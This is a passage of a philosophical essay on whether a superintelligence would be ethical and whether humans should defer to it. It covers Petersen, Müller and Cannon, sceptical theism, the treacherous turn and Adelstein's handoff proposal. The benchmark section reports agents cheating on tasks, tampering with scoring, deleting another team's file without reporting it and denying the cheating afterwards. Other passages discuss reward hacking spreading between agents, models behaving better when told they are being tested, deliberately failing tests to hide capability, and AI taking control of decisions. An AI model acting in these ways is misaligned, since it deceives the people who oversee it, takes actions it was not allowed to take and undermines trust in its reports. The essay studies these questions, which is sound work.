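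Coherence may not be enough for ethics, since a tyrant could aim at the greatest possible suffering with perfect consistency. Petersen accepts that this is a serious objection and tries to answer it by asking what a machine would believe about its own identity. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman called Hortense, who is as indifferent to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to stop herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen argues that being a single agent over time means cooperating with one's future selves.

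The boundaries of a self are especially unclear for software, because a program can copy itself, split, or design a successor. Petersen argues that such a mind would see no real difference between a future self that carries on its goals and a descendant that does. He then applies the same reasoning to the machine's human designers, who stand to it roughly as it stands to its successors, and concludes that it should look to their goals when working out its own. It would realise that they wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and would not bury them in useless ones. The designers' goals are continuous with those of other people, so the machine would eventually look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which, Petersen says, "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

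The step backwards, to sharing the goals of predecessors, is the hardest to accept. A mind has an obvious reason to want its successors to share its goals, since they will be the ones pursuing them, but it has no such reason to share its predecessors' goals. People can understand why their parents wanted them to take over the family farm and still choose another career. Petersen could reply that a mind unsure of its goal has no better evidence than what its makers intended. That is true if the mind is trying to work out what its makers meant, but it might be trying to answer a different question.

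Petersen was right that developers would not write complex goals out by hand. They train today's models instead, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain results and adjusts it to do more of whatever earned the reward. But developers can change a model's goals this way, much as people train a dog, without the model reasoning about whether the new goal is more coherent than the old one. So even if a machine must learn its goals, it may not learn them in the way Petersen's argument requires.

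He concedes that if someone managed to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, a superintelligence could have a simple goal that it never needed to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". Allowing for this and for doubts about the other steps, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI threatens human survival relies on the premise that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and on the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but argue that they can't be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each. A mind that escapes human control must have general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes being able to step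 back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal somebody else has set. They compare a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a far more powerful version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who warn about AI suppose that this program might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they do not suppose it might realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second. If the program is too narrow to question its goal, it should also be too narrow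 to look beyond the board and plot against humanity.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider every one of these thoughts without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose the machine considers the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means that it would win fewer games of Go, the claim is false, and a superintelligence would see that. If "bad" means that there would be less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the claim may well be true, but the machine could agree with it and not care. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. It includes everything Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, because a mind can do all of that reasoning in pursuit of a goal.

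This counts against the idea that stepping back from a goal must improve it, but Häggström admits it does not show that stepping back never would. His reasoning assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like winning at Go, which it could not keep for long if the Tall Order were true. Müller and Cannon therefore show that a superintelligence could question its purposes, but where that would lead depends on the same claims about moral truth and motivation as before.

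Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that humans revise their goals, but humans have many goals and usually criticise one in the light of others. For example, a man who cuts his working hours because he misses his children already loved them. A mind with only one purpose would have no other purpose by which to criticise it, while a mind with a mix of purposes might revise them much as people do, with results that depended on the mix. Häggström sketches a similar possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk. As a mind reflects, its goal changes until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it could settle on only one. There might instead be a moderate number of goals where it could settle, like valleys in a landscape. People could then choose which valley a superintelligence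 started in, but not the exact goal it settled on.

### True values that leave humans out

Suppose that there are moral truths, and that a superintelligence would find them and follow them. Many people would relax at this point. The philosopher Tim Mulgan thinks they should not. In *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, he calls such optimism "illicitly anthropocentric". People expect the correct values to be friendly to humans because they picture humans discovering them. But a superintelligence trying to understand why the universe exists might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God, to whom humans are simply irrelevant. Even one that its makers had designed to be friendly might then set people aside, reluctantly, for the sake of something higher. (Whether people could still call those values good is a further question.)

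The same thing could happen with moral theories that humans already take seriously, which are easier to picture than a cosmic purpose. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so it would take them apart.

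Hendrycks considers other moral theories and finds them little better. A machine that followed Kant would not lie to people or kill them, but it might do little for their welfare, and they could end up living badly in a world built by and for machines. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it, and concluded that they would choose rules that protect the worst off. That sounds safer, but Hendrycks observes that people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow. Machines might similarly leave out humans.

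Müller and Cannon suggest that if human extinction were the ethically best outcome, "we should probably not call this a risk". This holds only if risk is measured by agent-neutral value. A patient whose organs would save five other people has good reason to see the surgeon as a danger, even if the surgeon is right that more people would live. Likewise, humans would lose just as much whether or not they ought to make way for better values. For them, moral realism could make the prospect worse. If there are no moral truths, or none that would motivate a superintelligence, its makers have a chance of giving it purposes that include people. That chance may disappear if there are moral truths that would motivate it and they leave people out.

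Hendrycks concludes that it would be "folly" to bet the future of humanity on all of these claims being true. He also doubts that moral knowledge would be enough to control behaviour, since selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in humans and might do so in machines. He expects competition to favour AI systems that put their own survival and spread first. If so, even if the wisest machines were good, they might not be the ones that prevailed.

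Mulgan argues that if people assume Hume was right and try to make a machine friendly, they might end up worse off than if they had left it alone. He thinks a machine can be reliably kind to people only if it understands, from the inside, what it is like to have hopes that others can thwart and relationships that can go badly. That understanding would make it a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents, perhaps on something that excludes humans. A machine without such understanding might be extremely good at achieving its goals and never change them. That is possible, but a machine left alone is hardly safe either, since one whose only goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms in people to make them. Mulgan's warning would be a reason to stop trying only if the correct values were likely to be worse for humans than a machine's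 default goals, and he gives no argument that they are.

### What present systems can show

One possible source of evidence is whether the more intelligent of today's AI systems behave better. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures that seem relevant. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

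Google's newer models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. An optimist could credit their greater intelligence, but developers try to train cheating out of their models, so a low rate may reflect that training more than intelligence. The differences between companies also fit this explanation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, says that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, cheated in 50.9% of runs. A better test of the hopeful argument would be to train models of several sizes in the same way and see whether the larger ones cheated less.

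A model's conduct can also change a great deal in response to what other agents do, while its intelligence stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat. When Vaid gave agents a new problem, with no record of anyone else's work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

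AI models also show a gap between knowing what is right and doing it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Models like these can explain why cheating is wrong. A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge always motivates could reply that the models are only repeating words, and nobody yet has a way to settle that question.

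Such tests also measure conduct against rules people already accept, but the hope is that a superintelligence would find moral truths people have missed. If it did, it might have good reasons to break some of those rules, and Gray Swan would have to count it as a cheat.

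## Can purposes be called good if humans could never recognise them as good?

A superintelligence that found moral truths people have missed might pursue purposes that look pointless or cruel to all humans. Anyone who still called those purposes good would have to explain what they meant by "good". Philosophers of religion have long argued about this, because many of them believed in a God whose mind was far above the human one and whose actions were often hard to reconcile with goodness. Some of their arguments about God also apply to a machine.

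### Mansel, Mill and Kant

In 1858 the Oxford philosopher and clergyman Henry Mansel gave the Bampton Lectures on Christian theology. Critics had complained that some Christian doctrines were immoral, such as the doctrine that an innocent man suffered for the sins of the guilty. In *Lecture VII* Mansel answered that they had no right to measure God by human morality. He believed in an absolute morality, identical with God's nature, but thought that no human could say what it was. Human morality, he argued, depends on human circumstances. The commandment against killing applies only to beings who can die, and the one against stealing only to beings who own things. People have a duty to forgive partly because they are weak and need forgiveness themselves, and neither is true of God. Vinge's doubts about promises and blame among merging minds are a later version of this idea.

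Mansel allowed that some supposed commands are too plainly corrupt to have come from God, and he described God as beyond the human moral law "though not opposed to it". But if nobody can say what absolute morality is, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether something is beyond human morality or opposed to it.

In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*, John Stuart Mill (1865) argued that words like "just" and "merciful" have only the meaning people give them when they talk about one another. Someone who applies them to God must mean the same qualities in a greater degree, just as infinite space is still space. If God's goodness is something else, which people know nothing about, then people who call God good are saying nothing about him. Mill thought that saying God's goodness may differ in kind from human goodness was a roundabout way of saying that God may not be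 good. He did not deny that such a being might rule the world, but he said he would go to hell rather than call it good.

Mill also made the more practical objection that believers take a great deal on God's word, but have no reason to expect the truth unless God's honesty means the same as a good person's honesty. People would have the same problem with a superintelligence that claimed to be good in some sense of its own, because it might also be honest only in some sense of its own.

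*The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (Mansel, 1866) replies to Mill that the meaning of "good" varies with what it describes. A good father and a good son have different duties, but nobody thinks the word has two unrelated meanings. Mansel imagined a father telling his young son that some of a father's actions may seem unwise to a child, who knows less and has other duties. He thought the boy would sound ridiculous if he answered with Mill's speech.

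Mill could accept all of this. When the son grows up and learns his father's reasons, he can see that they were good, so he and his father were using the same standard. Mill objects to a standard that nobody could connect with ordinary goodness even after learning everything. Suppose a superintelligence empties a city and refuses to say why. If it did so because it foresaw an earthquake, it was good in the ordinary sense, and people lacked only a fact. If it acted on a value that no human would care about even after a full explanation, Mill would say that "good" is the wrong word for that value.

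Immanuel Kant had made a related point eighty years earlier in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that people cannot learn what morality is by copying examples, because they must already know which examples deserve copying. They must compare even the Holy One of the Gospel with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence's power and discoveries could not show that it was good. People would have to compare it with an ideal, and the only ideal they have is their own.

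Kant thought this ideal came from reason itself and so applied to every rational being. Mansel objected that the moral law seems universal only because "human intelligence is made the representative of all." He argued that people can imagine other minds only by assuming that those minds resemble their own. This objection is serious when the other mind is a machine. But even if the ideal is only a human one, people must still compare anyone with it before they can call them holy.

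The ideal can also improve. Mansel observed that moral understanding has advanced by small steps, which suggests that it could advance further. A Roman slave owner who compared an abolitionist with his own ideal might well have disapproved of him. So a purpose that nobody recognises as good today may still be good in the ordinary sense. It is a much stronger claim that a purpose is good even though humans could never recognise it as good, however patiently someone explained it.

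### Reasons that people cannot see

Mill's rule allows for a being that is good in the ordinary sense but has reasons people cannot see. Philosophers called sceptical theists use this to answer the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow so much suffering. A standard example is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Nobody can think of a greater good that required this, and some philosophers conclude that there probably isn't one, and therefore that there is probably no God.

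In 1984 Stephen Wykstra proposed a condition for such an inference. People may conclude something from how things look only if it is reasonable to think that things would probably look different if the conclusion were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it has no bacteria on it. The needle would look the same if it were covered in them, so the inspection is no reason to believe the announcement. Wykstra thinks that people who look for God's reasons and find none are in the doctor's position. He compares them to an infant, who cannot evaluate its parents' plans for its life.

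Failing to find a good reason for a harmful act is weaker evidence that there was none when the agent's mind is far above the onlooker's. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that the agent had a good reason and that it had none, and would never find a reason where there was none. If the agent is a neighbour, the onlooker might miss a good reason one time in five. Failing to find one then raises the chance that there was none from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. If the agent's mind is so far above the onlooker's that the onlooker would miss a good reason 19 times in 20, the chance rises only to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

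Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, argues that people have no good reason to think that the goods and evils they know of are representative of all the goods and evils there are. He leaves open whether they are representative. An atheist could agree with him, and so could someone who thinks a superintelligence might discover goods that no human has thought of.

Wykstra at first held that suffering was no evidence against God. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he later called this "reckless" and accepted that suffering is some evidence for atheism, though not enough to justify being an atheist.

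Paul Draper offers a different argument from evil, which does not depend on searching for God's reasons. He asks which hypothesis better predicts the world's pleasure and pain: that a good God made the world, or that whatever produced life was indifferent to it. Pain mostly serves a biological function, such as teaching animals to avoid fire, and there is little sign that it also serves a moral one, such as punishing the wicked. This is roughly what we would expect if the source of life were indifferent. In *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* (CORNEA is Wykstra's name for his condition), Draper grants that if people would not expect to know God's reasons, their failure to explain suffering is not strong evidence against God, but he thinks Wykstra's defence has a different flaw.

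Draper's kind of comparison would also work for a superintelligence. If it took apart forests and towns whenever it needed materials, people's failure to find a justification might prove little, but they would expect this behaviour from a machine that did not care about them. A sceptical theist could answer that nobody can predict what a good superintelligence would do, so the comparison cannot be made. That answer leaves open the possibility that the machine is good, but people could then no longer expect anything in particular from a good machine, so Mill would question whether the word "good" still meant anything.

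### What the doubt costs

This sort of doubt spreads to other judgements. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, describes a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. The walker should obviously call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist admits that, for all anyone knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, and so seems to have no idea whether helping would be right. Kindness is open to the same doubt, because a rescue might lead to something dreadful. And if God can have unknown reasons for allowing suffering, God can also have them for lying, perhaps about heaven.

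The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies from sceptical theists. Some say God has commanded people to help, though this assumes God is not deceiving them about the command. Others say the greater good may come from God's permitting an evil rather than from the evil itself. Parents may let a child neglect homework and risk a bad mark, because having the choice teaches responsibility, but they would be delighted if the child did the work. On this view, the walker can rescue the child without preventing the greater good.

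A more general reply is that the goods people know about may be a fair sample of those that determine human duties, even if they are a poor sample of those that determine what God should do. People could then go on rescuing children while suspending judgement about a superintelligence. The reply would be less useful if they had to decide whether to help or resist the superintelligence, because their duty would then depend partly on how good its purposes were.

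### Danaher and the treacherous turn

Danaher's main subject is an argument about AI. Developers might keep a new system in a closed simulation and release it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom objects that a system with bad purposes would also behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and he calls the moment when its behaviour changes the treacherous turn. Danaher argues that this objection has the same structure as sceptical theism. Sceptical theists refuse to infer real evil from apparent evil because God's mind is so far above the observer's, and Bostrom refuses to infer real benevolence from apparent benevolence because the AI's mind is too.

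If so, Bostrom's position may have equally serious drawbacks. He adds that an AI might deliberately fail some tests to hide how capable it had become. Danaher asks whether IBM's Watson, which played a television quiz, or Google's self-driving car might already be hiding its abilities and waiting to act. Someone could take this as proof that the argument is absurd. The argument resembles David Hume's point that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has risen every day so far, which everyone rightly ignores when making plans. Or someone could accept the argument and conclude that all AI research should stop. Danaher endorses neither conclusion. He thinks people who argue about superintelligence need to settle how seriously to take mere possibilities.

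The best defence of Bostrom is that his doubt, unlike Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise, has a specific cause. An AI with bad purposes may have a great deal to gain by passing a test. Danaher himself mentions another difference, this time between religious belief and AI testing. Believers think God made everything, so everything they see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas testers would have watched a superintelligence only in an artificial setting. Bostrom's suspicion is also less far-fetched than it was in 2015, because in a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that it was in a benchmark.

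Despite this reply, good behaviour can still be evidence of good purposes. Under Wykstra's condition, it is evidence to the extent that a system with bad purposes would probably have behaved differently. Being considerate in an obvious test hardly meets this condition, but passing up a chance to seize power meets it much better if the system has every reason to think that the chance is real and that nobody is watching. Even then, the behaviour is evidence only against a hidden bad purpose, and does not help people judge a purpose that is beyond human moral knowledge.

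### Moral Twin Earth

Mill assumed that people know what they mean by "good", but philosophers have found its meaning surprisingly hard to explain. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which its people call "water", is not H₂O. Many philosophers think that "water" on that planet refers to the other liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "There is no water here" does not contradict a local who says "There is plenty". Some moral realists thought that "good" works the same way, referring to whatever property in fact governs people's use of the word.

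Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1991), in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth*, tested this idea with a story. Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "right" follows what has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth it follows certain duties, whatever the consequences, perhaps because the people there are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. Both populations use the word when they decide what to do and when they praise or blame one another. Now someone from Earth says it is right to break a promise to save two strangers, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", both claims could be true, because they would be about different things. But most people who hear the story think the two speakers disagree, which Horgan and Timmons took as evidence against the realists' theory. The two words seem to share a meaning because they play the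 same role in people's lives, even though different properties govern their use.

This suggests an answer to Mill. A superintelligence might have a word that played the role of "good" but applied to things no human would choose. People could then say that it disagreed with them about what is good, rather than that it was good in some unknown sense. The disagreement alone would be no reason to think the superintelligence was right.

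### "Ought" and "ought*"

The philosopher Matti Eklund considers a more troubling possibility, in which the two communities' words guide action in the same way but pick out different acts. Tristram McPherson, in a review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), explains the difficulty with a character called Bad Guy, but a superintelligence would also work as the example. Suppose it dismantles a city to build a computer, and people tell it that it ought not to have done that. It correctly replies that it did what it ought* to have done, where "ought*" is its own word, and that people who spend electricity on hospitals are not doing what they ought* to do. The machine can meet every criticism with a matching one, and neither side is mistaken. Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) raises the same problem for a single person, who knows that they ought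 to do one thing and ought* to do another, and cannot do both.

Anyone who says that the human concept is better, or that everyone ought to use "ought", is already using human concepts, and the machine could say that everyone ought* to use "ought*". Lau (2024), in *How to choose normative concepts*, describes this as a dilemma for those Eklund calls ardent realists, who believe that reality itself favours some ways of living over others. They have to explain why reality favours their concepts without assuming that it does. They might say that "ought" refers to a more fundamental property than "ought*" does. Eklund answers that a property can be more fundamental without mattering more. For instance, electric charge is more fundamental than pain, but hardly anyone thinks it matters more.

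Many mathematicians accept a similar situation in geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry but not in others, and these mathematicians see no point in asking which geometry is true, since each is true of its own kind of space. Some philosophers think morality might be like this, and Eklund argues that their challenge is in effect the same as his. But mathematicians can accept more than one geometry, whereas the city can't be both dismantled and left standing.

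Eklund thinks ardent realists' only defensible option may be to deny that the case is possible. Perhaps any word that plays the full role of "ought" must refer to the same thing, whoever uses it. Then whenever people and the superintelligence disagreed about what ought to be done, at least one of them would be wrong. This kind of realist can make sense of purposes that are good even though humans could never recognise them as good. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, and "good" might similarly refer to something that humans cannot fully detect. However, McPherson notes that leading theories of how words refer imply that the case is possible.

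In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson argues that ardent realists can answer Eklund without any special theory of reference. He also thinks Eklund is too quick to dismiss the idea that only some concepts pick out genuinely normative properties. But realists who allow that "ought" and "ought*" might pick out different acts have to accept the unpleasant possibility that humans could have only true beliefs about what they ought to do, act on all of them, and still get things wrong because the machine had the better concept.

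Anti-realists have less trouble here, because they never claimed that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Some of them, known as expressivists, think that calling something good expresses approval of it rather than describing it. They can condemn the machine's purposes and fight them, while admitting that the machine may condemn theirs and that no further fact settles the matter. They could also call a purpose good if people would approve of it after learning more and thinking more clearly, and this would cover many things that nobody values today. But if people would still reject it after every improvement a human mind could undergo, an anti-realist who judges from a human standpoint has no basis for calling it good, and ends up agreeing with Mill.

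The puzzle does not arise for every machine. McPherson says that if Bad Guy's rules were only those of a horrible game he enjoyed, people could criticise his decision to play it. Similarly, a paperclip-making machine might have an aim but no concept that played the role of "ought". People could then call its aim bad without facing a rival moral verdict from the machine.

### A machine is not good by definition

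The comparison with God is limited because sceptical theists are defending a being that is good by definition, and a superintelligence is not. Many of them also think they have other grounds for believing in God, so they need to show only that suffering does not overturn this belief. Their argument can protect trust that people already have, but it gives them no reason to start trusting a machine. Suppose again that people would miss a good reason 19 times in 20. A believer who was 95% sure that God had a good reason for allowing some evil, and then failed to find one, should still be almost 95% sure. Someone who gave a machine only a 10% chance of having a good reason should end up at about 9.5% after the same failed search.

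Mansel trusted God because he thought that God had planted conscience in human beings, and must therefore be better than the best that conscience could ask for. A superintelligence did not give people their consciences. If it has a conscience, it may have got it from people, through training that might not have worked. It could also be mistaken, as a perfect being could not.

Wykstra's comparison with infants and parents has a similar weakness. It relies on the fact that most parents love their children, but an infant is no better at evaluating a kidnapper's plans than a parent's. William Rowe, who made the burning fawn famous, objected to the comparison even in God's case. Loving parents may put a child through an operation it cannot understand, but they stay and comfort it, and many people who suffer feel no such comfort from God. A superintelligence with good but incomprehensible purposes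 might be expected to offer people some reassurance, but so would a kidnapper who wanted the child to keep quiet.

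## Should humans trust the moral verdict of a wiser mind?

People often rely on judgements they cannot check. A patient who knows no medicine can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, but can find out where the doctor trained, how earlier patients fared, whether a second doctor agrees, and whether the first earns a commission on the drugs prescribed. Humans who could not judge a superintelligence's purposes might similarly look for evidence that it is trustworthy. Accepting its moral verdicts because it is a better judge, without seeing the reasons for them, would be moral deference. Philosophers disagree about whether moral deference is acceptable even when the judge is an ordinary, trustworthy human.

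### Taking someone's word for what is right

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Nobody minds if this person takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong without thinking further. If the friend knows that it is wrong, the person would gain knowledge by believing her, so this reluctance is puzzling. People also feel that they ought to think the question through for themselves, even though their own judgement may be no more reliable than the friend's, so doubts about her reliability don't fully explain the reluctance.

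Hills explains this by arguing that morality requires understanding as well as knowledge. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words, and work out what it implies about leather shoes or oysters. Telling someone the answer does not give them these abilities, just as telling someone how to ride a bicycle does not enable them to ride one. Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves for an action. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but does not act on the reasons that make the action right.

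Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more suspect than relying on them for other beliefs. She admits that some cases are disturbing, such as a man who sees a drowning child, can't decide whether to ruin his new suit, and phones a friend to ask. But this disturbs people because he needed to ask. In a more ordinary case, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to have the richer set of parents pay more. The friend has no money at stake, so she is less likely to be biased. She may also be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a student misses.

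Both of Sliwa's reasons could apply to a superintelligence. People deciding how much of the universe humans should get are in much the same position as the couple. But the couple already care about fairness and want help applying it, whereas a superintelligence might tell people to adopt a standard they had never accepted. Sliwa anticipates this worry and answers that when accepting a new moral norm on someone's word seems wrong, it isn't wrong because it relies on testimony. She also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between learning a norm and learning to apply it.

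Hills makes exceptions too. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, and who should believe women when they tell him that a man is sexist. Hills says some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her earlier work, adds that deference may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would not necessarily give anyone more understanding.

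If a superintelligence's purposes are beyond human moral knowledge, every human is in Peter's position. Understanding would not be available, so people could choose only between a reliable verdict and a poor guess of their own, and Hills's ideal gives them little reason to prefer the guess. Deference would still have a drawback on her account, because people who accepted a verdict without understanding it could not extend it to the next case. They would have to ask again every time, and they might not notice if the answers started to go wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give people understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. On that view, a superintelligence that reasoned with people would do them more good than one that only issued verdicts, as far as they could follow its reasoning.

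### Rachels on unlimited obedience

Accepting one verdict is different from promising to accept them all. The philosopher James Rachels thought that no moral agent could make such a promise, and in *God and human attitudes* (1971) he used this to argue that God cannot exist. In the later version, *God and Moral Autonomy*, he argues that calling a being God means saying that it deserves worship, and that worshipping it means accepting its unlimited claim on one's obedience. When Abraham prepared to kill his son because God told him to, he did what a worshipper has committed himself to doing. But a moral agent must, in the end, do what he or she judges to be right. Nobody can be committed to both, so Rachels concludes that no being could deserve worship and that there can be no God.

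The philosopher Philip Quinn replied in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975) that this argument is unsound. A believer might say, for instance, that no real conflict can arise, because a perfectly good God would never command anything wrong. Rachels answers, much as Kant did, that people must judge a being for themselves before they can call it perfectly good. So if a command seems wrong by their own best judgement, they have reason to doubt that God gave it.

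His point about obedience matters more here than his conclusion about God, because he means it to cover any authority, including the law and the customs of one's society. He accepts that people may take advice, and may sometimes even follow an adviser blindly if they are ignorant, inexperienced or short of time. But he objects to following others blindly as a general way of life, and to giving up one's own judgement on a question where one is reasonably confident.

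Some theologians hold that human consciences are too corrupt for people to rely on. Rachels replies that someone who obeys God for this reason has still judged, unaided, that whatever God requires is right. Similarly, anyone who would hand moral decisions to a superintelligence because humans are bad at making them must rely on human judgement to decide to hand them over. If that judgement is too poor for particular moral questions, humans need some reason to trust it on this one. There may be a reason, since patients who could never diagnose themselves often choose good doctors, although they can find out whether a doctor's other patients got better.

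### Adelstein's case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should eventually hand off to AI systems, giving them the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would reflect on moral philosophy and change their priorities when good arguments required it, rather than simply carry out present human values.

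He gives three reasons for a handoff: virtue, competence and speed. Evolution did not shape humans to be good, he says, whereas developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, with no obvious upper limit. He thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and suspects he would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. A superintelligence would also be better at hard practical problems, such as dividing up the resources of space without a wasteful race to grab them. And during an intelligence explosion, some threats might develop faster than any human could respond.

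Competence and speed are easy to grant, but they support a handoff only if the AI is also virtuous, because a fast and clever agent with bad purposes does more damage than a slow and stupid one. The evidence for virtue is mixed. Models give considerate answers in conversation, but Gray Swan found in tests that some of them often cheat when working as agents. Adelstein agrees that nobody should make the handoff yet.

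Adelstein wants the AI systems to do philosophy because he thinks one wrong answer could waste almost everything. Suppose a civilisation must choose between ten billion excellent lives, each scoring 100, and a hundred trillion lives that are barely worth living, each scoring 1. The excellent lives add up to a trillion and the poor ones to a hundred trillion, so if only the total matters, a civilisation that chose the excellent lives would achieve 1% of what it could have. Other philosophers hold that an extra life improves the world only if it scores above some critical level. If that level is 10, the excellent lives are worth 0.9 trillion and the poor ones minus 900 trillion. Adelstein doubts that people would act on the right answer even if an AI told them. He guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world,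 and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of that.

He would hand off only after the systems had met six conditions:

1. Alignment. There is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, either because they have behaved well when they had important chances to misbehave or because researchers can read their motives from their internal workings.
2. Philosophical aptitude. They want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people do not, and do philosophy better than the best humans, as judged by surveys of philosophers or by specially designed tests.
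3. No lock-in. They remain willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
4. Coherence. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current models.
5. Intelligence. They are clever enough for the decisions people give them, and vastly cleverer than humans before they get most of them.
6. Testing. They have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and have then spent a period advising humans on larger ones.

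The conditions on alignment and aptitude are in tension. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why an AI aligned with human values would ever endorse a different morality, since doing so would seem to make it misaligned. Adelstein could answer that its makers should make it aim at what is truly good rather than at what humans now value. But then people could not tell from its verdicts whether the alignment had succeeded, because an AI that had found a surprising moral truth might recommend the same bizarre things as one that had acquired alien values.

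### What if people disliked the answer?

Someone might believe that there are moral truths and that the AI had found them, and still not want it to act on them. Adelstein explains this by distinguishing two ways of caring about the good. An environmentalist may care about particular good things, such as forests and rivers, which is caring about the good *de re*. Someone else may care about whatever is good, whether or not it turns out to include forests, which is caring about the good *de dicto*. If the AI concluded that wild forests contain far more suffering than happiness and should be removed, the second person would be surprised but would want it to carry on, while the environmentalist would want it to stop.

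In response, Adelstein suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while the AI uses the rest of the universe as it thinks best. Since most people care much more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, nearly everyone would get most of what they wanted. He admits that some uses of those galaxies might still horrify people. He also argues that leaving humans in charge could be worse by anyone's standards, because they might mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds. Separately, he argues that human values will drift over the long run whatever anyone does.

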